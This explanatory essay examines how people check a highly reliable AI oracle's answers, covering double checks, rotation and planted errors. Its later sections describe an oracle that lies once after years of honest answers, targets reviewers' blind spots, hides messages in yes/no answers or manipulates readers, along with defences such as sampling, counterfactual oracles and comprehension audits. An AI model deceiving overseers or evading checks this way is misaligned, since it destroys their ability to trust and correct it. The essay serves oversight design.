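Most of the office's answers need people to check them, and people, unlike proof-checking software, can get bored. To keep them attentive, the office might add a second checker or change checkers regularly. A second checker usually adds less than the office would expect, because people tend to check less when they know somebody else is checking. Telling checkers they will be scored individually seems to prevent much of this loss. There is less evidence for rotation, and it can do harm if the new checkers don't know which mistakes the oracle tends to make.

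### Two people who share a check

The argument for a second checker comes from engineering, where a spare device covers for one that fails. As the formula for correlated misses showed, a second person helps less when both find the same errors hard to see. Unlike spare devices, people also know about each other, and someone who expects a colleague to catch an error has less reason to look for it. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing.

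In a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues, people monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less often. But because people working alone checked almost everything, the experiment couldn't show whether a pair would do better than one person.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to supervise an automated system that made 144 reports on the plant's reaction chambers. To check a report fully, they had to open two readings. Some people checked the reports alone. Others learned that the person next to them was checking the same reports and that only the pair's joint result would count.

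| | Reports fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person sharing the task | 85 |
| Both people sharing the task, combined | 125 |
| Two people who each check as much as someone alone (calculated) | 137 |

The last row assumes that each person independently checks 78% of the reports, leaving only about 5% unchecked by both. The real pairs achieved about half of the expected gain. Their lead over people working alone was small enough to be due to chance, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Most of the lead came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while people sharing the task checked slightly less.

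The automation in that experiment never failed. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), it did fail, and people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two partners together found no more failures than one person working alone.

How much a 25% drop matters depends on how good people are by themselves. Let h be the share of errors that someone catches alone, and f the fraction by which sharing lowers it. If the two people's misses are unrelated, the pair catches

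1 − [1 − h(1 − f)]²

| One person alone | Pair, no drop in effort | Pair, 25% drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

A second checker still helps if each person working alone would catch only half of the errors, as the office's reluctant reader does. If each would catch 95% alone, the pair does worse than one person. Larger groups are more likely to do worse than one person. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2004 calculation by Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but bigger crews would do worse.

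### Checking after somebody else

In an office, a second person would more often check an answer after the first has passed it. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with people who inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

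The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at. Half the students worked alone. The others were given boards that a robot arm had supposedly already checked and marked for defects. The marks were correct on the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects on the last 80.

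Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, even though both groups spent the same time searching and uncovered about 90% of each board. A supervisor would not have been able to detect the problem from a log of their activity, as with the students who opened the right gauges and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An ordinary two-sided test on the reported statistics gives about a 7% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. Students in the robot group also saw 19 red marks on the last 80 boards, which may have drawn their attention away from the unmarked defects. That distraction would come from seeing the answer first and would arise even if nobody was loafing.

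The robot and the student together still did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if students left its correct marks in place, together they found about 94 of 96, or 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. Similarly, an office with an accurate oracle is better off than one without it, even if its readers become worse at finding the errors that remain.

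### Crews

Aircraft have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events they had to respond to. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted instruments the students knew to be reliable, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

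In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second crew member would help catch an automated aid's errors. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but not to miss fewer events. The researchers did not record how often each person checked the instruments, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Both crew members may have looked at everything and trusted the aid for the same reasons.

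*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) includes nine studies from outside healthcare, and two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. Some of these studies were on proofreading, which is closer to office work than flying is. Some of the nine probably overlap with the experiments above, and most were only of fair quality. Having two people search together was also one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments on rare targets.

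Comparing two checkers with one may be too generous to the second checker, because it ignores the extra time they take. In Lijo's model, where an error takes five minutes to find on average, one person who checks for five minutes finds it 63% of the time. Adding a second person for five minutes raises this to 86%, but so does letting the first person check for ten. A second checker helps more than extra time only if they know or notice something the first doesn't.

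### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses almost always did one, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be.

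These required checks had no reliable association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and errors were less likely when nurses chose to do it (0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Checking may work better when nurses do it because they see a reason to. But the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in general or had more time that day.

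Each double check took 6.4 minutes. At that rate, double-checking all 10,000 of the office's answers would take about 1,070 hours a year.

In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, a nurse explained skipping the full checking process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." A reader who has seen an oracle answer the same kind of question correctly for months could say the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list other reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Readers who think the oracle knows more than they do may also hesitate to question its answers.

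Even an independent second check catches fewer extra errors than might be expected. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines in a simulated ward, with errors planted among them. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. Double checks would have caught about 89% if the second nurse had been as careful as someone checking alone and the two nurses' misses had been unrelated.

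Only experienced nurses benefited.

| | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors as the only checker than as the first of two, which suggests that they relied on the second nurse to find what they missed. The trial also planted far more errors than nurses meet in real work, so nurses in an ordinary ward, or readers in the office, would have even less reason to expect a second look to find anything.

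Other trials are more encouraging. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) describes a simulation in which double checks caught more medication errors than single checks. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports that regular cross-checking between doctors reduced medical errors in CHARMED, a randomised trial in emergency departments, where one doctor often manages a patient alone. Second readers in breast screening also find cancers that the first reader missed, as described earlier. However, the people in these cases were checking patients, mammograms or medicines that could easily have a problem, whereas an oracle's answers rarely do.

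### What keeps both people checking?

Cymek's 2018 study also tested a remedy. People who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair then did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found a similar but incomplete recovery among 46 people when crewmates were told that each person's monitoring would be tracked.

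These participants expected only to hear how they had done, with no reward or punishment. That makes the private scores suggested earlier look more promising, since each reader would still get a personal result. But the participants presumably assumed that the researchers would see their scores too, so scores that no manager sees may have less effect.

Real errors are too rare for the office to use them to score people's checking. Planted errors could make a second checker more useful, because they let the office tell each person separately what they caught and missed.

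Merely making people identifiable seems to do less. Asking peer reviewers to sign their reports made no reliable difference in the 1998 trial by Godlee et al. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

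Cameras have a small effect. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had 100 students search for tools among other objects, once while two cameras filmed them and once unobserved. When 2% of images contained a tool, the students missed 30.7% of the tools while filmed and 33.4% while unobserved. Their criterion fell slightly, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. An equal improvement in the office would catch one more error about every four years, which doesn't seem enough to justify filming people.

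Another remedy is to give the two people different work. According to a research review by Karau and Williams, people loaf more when a colleague performs well and when their own contribution duplicates someone else's. Both are true of somebody who rechecks an oracle's answer after a competent reader has passed it. An office could instead have one person compare every figure and date with the source while the other looks for missing exceptions, and put each person's name beside their part. Neither could then assume that the other had covered their part. But the office would lose the chance for one person to catch the other's errors, and none of the studies above tested such a division.

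It also helps to tell checkers exactly what to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a 2010 simulation in which second nurses looked for medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Specific instructions help only with errors that somebody has foreseen. Asking a checker to find the deadline in a contract and write it down will expose a wrong deadline in the AI's answer, but not a missing exception.

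Social loafing may also be less common at work than in laboratories. A 2022 review by Hüffmeier and colleagues reports that members of real groups often make more effort, not less. The University of Münster's page on this research, *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, says that a central trigger of this extra effort is the feeling that others depend on one's contribution. Rowers or a sales team can see that others depend on them, but a second checker who has found nothing for a year probably can't, unless the office gives them a part of the work that nobody else will do.

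### Short turns

If adding checkers does not solve the problem, an office could rotate them. The simplest way is to give them short turns so that they don't get tired. In the European Union, airport screeners may look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before taking a ten-minute break or moving to another job at the checkpoint.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) says that little evidence from baggage screening supports this limit, and that it probably comes from older laboratory studies of vigilance. Buser and colleagues ran two tests of the limit. In the laboratory test, one group of screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and another worked for an hour without stopping. Both groups kept up their performance for the full hour, and the breaks made no difference to performance, although working for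 longer may have caused more distress.

The other study followed screeners at a European airport for four months while they checked real bags from a quiet remote room for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over a session only when they had to examine many images per minute. They also worked faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on. Buser concludes that airports could consider turns of 30 to 40 minutes.

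Screeners differed a lot in how long they worked and how long they wanted to work. If those who tired quickly tended to stop early, the airport data would make long sessions look safer than they are for screeners as a whole. Both studies also suggest that people's willingness to reject a bag changes more than their ability to recognise a threat. A tired reader might therefore still be able to recognise an error but need more evidence before flagging it.

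A verifier who spends five minutes on each of the office's 40 daily answers would check for 200 minutes a day. Turns of 40 minutes would split this into five groups of eight answers, with other work in between. Because screeners' hit rate fell only under a heavy load, limiting the number of answers per hour may matter as much as limiting the length of a turn. Someone who reads two answers a day doesn't need either limit.

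### Time without the oracle

A second kind of rotation moves people between work with the AI system and the same work without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who oversee AI agents, along with regular practice at doing the task unaided, to prevent fatigue and preserve the expertise needed to judge the AI's output. These are only proposals. The flight-simulator experiments described earlier, in which people briefly took over from the automation, tested attention over an hour or two and didn't measure whether people keep their skills over years.

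Preserving skill might take much less manual work than keeping people alert. If each of the 20 readers worked out one answer a month without the oracle, and each answer took half an hour, the total would be 240 answers and 120 hours a year. The office could compare these answers with the oracle's, as in independent re-derivation. The comparison would almost never reveal an oracle error, but it would show readers what they had forgotten. Nobody knows whether one answer a month is enough to preserve skill.

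### Changing the verifier

The last kind of rotation replaces the person who checks a particular system, so that nobody becomes too used to it. Company auditors have the most experience with this. The European Union generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, partly because regulators worry that auditors come to trust a long-standing client too much.

Studies of auditors do not clearly support the worry that long relationships weaken scrutiny. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a company, and found no sign that they became more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may miss more because they don't know the business, but companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors.

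Rotation looked better in China, where the individual partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to a colleague after some years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner hadn't yet taken over when the first improvement appeared, so a more likely reason for it is that the departing partner expected a successor to go through the work, much as Cymek's participants expected feedback. The audit firm stayed the same, so the new partner could use its records and ask colleagues.

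In the office, a new verifier could miss many errors that an experienced one would catch. Suppose all ten of the year's errors are among 100 tax answers, and a verifier has 1,000 minutes for checking. A verifier who has learned that the oracle is weak on tax can spend ten minutes on each of those answers, which in Lijo's model catches 8.6 errors. A newcomer who spreads the same time evenly over all 10,000 answers has six seconds for each and catches about 0.2. The departing verifier should therefore leave a list of the oracle's past mistakes, and it would help if the two verifiers overlapped for a while.

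Rotation can end one verifier's habit of approving everything, but the next verifier may start with the same confidence in the oracle. A new auditor may have no opinion of a company's accounts, whereas a new verifier already knows that the oracle is nearly always right. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students trusted the AI model from their first conversation with it. Letting newcomers practise on the oracle's real mistakes before they begin would address this confidence more directly than rotation.

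The strongest evidence that changing verifiers' situation can improve their reports comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

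The trial changed assignment, pay and back-checks together, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked alone. It also addressed dishonesty more than inattention, since auditors had a financial reason to please the factories. An oracle's verifiers could face similar pressure if the company that sells it pays them, or if a manager wants answers quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody approve an AI system's output if they benefit from its approval.

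The office would need to adapt back-checks too. In Gujarat, false reports were common, so repeating a small share of the measurements was enough to expose them. The office's oracle makes so few errors that random back-checks, like re-deriving a random sample of answers, would seldom expose one that the verifier had missed. The office would learn much more by planting errors among the answers the verifier checks.

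## Would these measures work against a system that is trying to mislead its readers?

Planted errors, independent checks and fresh verifiers would probably expose a system that misled its readers often. They offer much less protection against a system that answers honestly for years and then lies once about something important. To guard against that, the office would have to check every answer that could do serious harm if false, and it may not be able to check some of them.

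### One false answer after years of true ones

The errors discussed so far were mostly honest mistakes, but researchers who study oracles have also long worried about deliberate falsehoods. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned that even an AI that acts only by answering questions would be hard to control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how an oracle with its own goals might try to gain power through its answers, for example by bribing or blackmailing people or by pretending to be benevolent. An oracle could seem benevolent by answering thousands of questions correctly, then give a false answer to an important question once its readers had stopped checking.

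A good record can't rule out that a system is trying to mislead its readers, because an honest system and a patient dishonest one would give the same answers until the dishonest one first lied. Testing the system beforehand may not reveal this either. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary AI models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to have harmful goals.

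Nick Bostrom thought that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from ours, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Armstrong (2013) considered oracles strictly safer than AI systems with more freedom to act, but warned that people could still fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the oracle.

### What are the chances of catching a lie?

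An office that can't check every answer might check a random sample. Let f be the share of answers it checks and h the share of errors that a check catches. The office exposes a particular falsehood only if it picks that answer and the check works, which has a probability of fh. The falsehood therefore escapes with probability 1 − fh. If the oracle tells k falsehoods and they escape independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − fh)^k. The chance of exposing at least one is

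1 − (1 − fh)^k

If the office checks 5% of answers and a check catches 80% of errors, fh is 0.04. The table compares this with more thorough checking.

| Falsehoods told | 5% of answers checked | 20% checked | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking 5% of answers would probably expose an oracle that told 50 lies, but it would miss a single lie 96% of the time. Even an oracle that lied often would do a lot of damage, because on average 24 lies would get through before the office caught one. The office might then mistake that lie for one of the ten ordinary errors the oracle makes each year.

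The risk of exposure might deter some lies. Suppose a successful lie gains the oracle G and exposure costs it L. Lying pays on average if

(1 − fh)G > fhL

When fh is 0.04, the threat of exposure deters a lie only if the oracle would lose more than 24 times what it would gain from the lie. An oracle that wanted to keep its readers' trust might therefore avoid small lies but still tell one that was worth more to it than all its future answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume this worst case, in which nothing is worth more to the oracle than escaping human control. If the oracle knew that the office would check the answer, a loss of a quarter of the gain would be enough to deter it.

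Readers need to check every answer in which one falsehood could cause serious harm before anyone could correct it, such as the dose of a dangerous drug or whether it is safe to switch off an alarm system. In the office, a 5% sample is 500 answers a year. If no more than 500 answers are this risky, the office could check all of them with the same effort and raise its chance of catching a lie among them from 4% to 80%. Independently re-deriving 500 answers would take about 250 hours and could catch convincing falsehoods that a review would miss.

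People in the office should decide which answers belong in this group, based on how they plan to use them. The oracle shouldn't influence the choice. The remaining answers would still be worth sampling, because many small lies can add up to a large harm, and sampling is good at exposing repeated lies.

The office also has to finish each important check before anyone acts on the answer. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the agent until 2.5 hours after that.

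### Lies that planted errors don't imitate

The office would probably estimate h from planted errors, but readers may be much worse at catching lies. Even realistic planted errors imitate only the oracle's ordinary mistakes, which occur wherever it happens to be weak. A dishonest oracle could instead choose the falsehood readers were least likely to notice.

Suppose the office plants equal numbers of five kinds of error, and readers catch 95% of four kinds and 20% of the fifth. Their overall score is 80%, but an oracle that had detected this weakness would use the fifth kind. If readers check 5% of answers, they have a 1% chance of catching each such lie. The office should therefore look at readers' lowest score for any kind of error as well as their overall score, even though scores for a single kind are less precise.

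An oracle can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out a fact that would change the reader's mind. *Superintelligence 15* raises a similar problem with AI systems that describe their plans for people to approve. Such a system would have to summarise a great deal, so people might notice a subtle flaw only if the system pointed it out.

Readers may also lack the knowledge to recognise a lie. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that people who don't know enough about the AI system they oversee may fail to detect its inaccurate outputs. Planted errors can't measure how readers would do on questions beyond everyone's competence, because organisers can plant an error only where they know the right answer. On such questions, h could be close to zero, and then so would the chance of exposing a lie, even if the office checked every answer.

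Finally, a system may learn what its readers inspect without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that starts when tired overseers approve answers that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers train the system on those approvals, it learns to produce more answers like that. Mitchell and colleagues add that a system able to predict what people are unlikely to inspect could keep its failures there.

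The sampling formula assumes that the office is as likely to check a lie as any other answer. To keep that true, the office can choose its sample at random after the oracle has answered, and prevent the oracle from seeing or being trained on records of checks and planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether a system's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire.

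### Skilled adversaries and checkable questions

Skilled adversaries could write planted errors that are more like lies. A person or another AI system would study how the readers work and try to get a falsehood past them, rather than imitate ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors in a similar way. It planted failures in records of real AI agents' work and measured how many Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal to go further by directing an AI system to sabotage research and seeing whether a company's oversight catches it.

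If the office's readers caught 30 out of 30 such errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The oracle might also be better at misleading readers than the adversary is. Because these errors are unusually hard to notice, it would be safer to use them in separate practice sets than among live answers.

The office could instead ask only questions whose answers it can check. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an imaginary conversation that starts with a proposal for an AI that only answers questions and ends with one limited to mathematical provability. But as described earlier, machine-checked proofs can't settle most of the office's questions.

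A correct answer can still serve the oracle's purposes. Suppose the office asks for a delivery schedule that meets 12 conditions, and thousands of schedules would meet them. A program can confirm that the oracle's schedule meets all 12, but not that the oracle chose it for an innocent reason. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed a way to get a solution that the system had not hand-picked, but according to a correction added to the post, the scheme doesn't work at all.

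An oracle with fewer possible answers has less room to manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe to read, such as "yes" and "no". This rules out a long persuasive message, but a "yes" can still be false, and several short answers could combine into a longer message.

*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* considers an AI that can only answer yes or no and starts afresh after every answer. It concludes that the AI might in principle smuggle out a message, but that its success in practice would depend on how well it could hide its dishonest answers. Checking a sample of the answers could help. At five yes-or-no answers per letter, a 20-letter message would take 100 answers. If half of these had to be false, checking 5% of answers would expose at least one false answer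 87% of the time.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Another approach is to remove the oracle's reason to mislead people. An oracle that earns a reward for accurate predictions has a reason to influence its readers, because a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors and so make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on answers that nobody reads. It works like this:

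1. Someone asks about a quantity that they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, which happens only rarely.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If the process erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

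Let X be the true result, a the oracle's answer and q the chance of erasure. If the reward after an erasure is −(X − a)², the expected reward is

−q[Var(X) + (mean(X) − a)²]

where the mean and variance are those of X when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect X, so the oracle can raise its expected reward only by moving a closer to the mean. Its best answer is therefore an honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when it has readers.

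Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions remained wrong, as the design implies. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

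Later, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supported this reasoning with a causal diagram showing that the oracle loses its incentive to influence the real world, because what happens there no longer affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changed the design so that erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, and people never lose a real answer.

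The design removes the motive to manipulate readers only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose. An oracle that had acquired other goals could still lie. The automatic scorer must also resist manipulation and be able to find out the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

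For a tax question, the office could have someone work out the answer independently and let a program compare it with the oracle's erased answer. If the office erased 1% of the oracle's answers, this would take about 50 hours a year. It couldn't save time by asking a second counterfactual oracle, because the first might then base its answer on a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and the protection would no longer hold.

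Readers also have to remember that the answers describe what would happen if nobody saw them. This suits warnings, which are meant to prevent the disasters they predict, but is less suitable for a sales forecast that customers and investors will read. Even an honest oracle makes mistakes, so the office would still need readers who check its answers.

### Testing the people who oversee AI

No published trial appears to have tested any of the four remedies on people reading the answers of a highly reliable AI system. The experiment by Jones and colleagues came fairly close, since its model argued for a falsehood after being right four times, but four conversations are a much shorter record than years of good answers. Pistillo and colleagues mention another trial, in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option and people chose that option 86% of the time, but we can't tell from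 that figure alone how often they would have chosen it anyway.

Two papers in 2026 proposed planted errors for people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries, and also suggest using them on the agents themselves. For example, someone might ask an agent to summarise a file that they had deliberately deleted, to see whether it admits that it can't. The office could ask its oracle to summarise a court ruling that doesn't exist. An invented summary would show that the oracle makes things up, but an honest reply might only mean that it had recognised the test.

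Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the people who review AI agents' work and to report the results. This would be part of a government standard for showing how much of their research the companies have handed over to AI. One test would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as code with a hidden way for an attacker to get in, and measure how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Another would plant flawed proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people, and count how many of the proposals they overrode.

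Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most about 0.0001% of all the activity. If those 50 were a random sample, even a perfect reviewer would have about a one-in-a-million chance of catching a particular flaw. In practice, the monitors and other AI systems select what people see, so a human reviewer's chance of catching a flaw depends mostly on whether those systems pass it on.

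A combined score can hide how well the reviewers are doing. A score of 99% could mean that the monitors caught 99% of planted flaws and the reviewers caught none of the rest, or that the monitors caught 90% and the reviewers caught 90% of the rest. A company should therefore report the reviewers' results separately.

Apollo's November 2026 report says that nobody had yet run such a test of these human reviewers, or at least published one. It cites airports' planted weapon images as a precedent, but says these tests probably overstate how much people catch in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

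### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand AI-assisted work, instead of whether they catch errors in it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, giving them too little notice to cram. The interview might last up to 90 minutes, and the people interviewed can't use AI to produce their answers. If they fail, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until they can show they understand it. The results should not affect their performance reviews.

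The office could do something similar by choosing an answer that a reader had accepted and asking the reader which rule it depends on and when that rule wouldn't apply. Nobody would have to write a false answer or withdraw one. Each audit would be informative even if the answer was correct, as 999 in 1,000 are, because a reader can accept a correct answer without understanding it.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find a problem. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, but poor at finding a single lie, since 17 random audits of 500 pieces of work would include any particular piece only 3.4% of the time. Auditors can also choose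 work because it is important, so they could examine every answer where a single lie would be disastrous.

Even then, a reader might pass the audit by repeating a clear but false explanation from the oracle. Auditors could make this harder by asking for evidence that the reader found independently. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make people check more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. But in the 1998 flight-simulator study described earlier, making pilots accountable did not reliably improve their performance.

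In the audits, Bodkin and colleagues don't expect people to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the industry currently understands. A team could therefore pass an audit even if its model was hiding something that nobody yet knows how to find.
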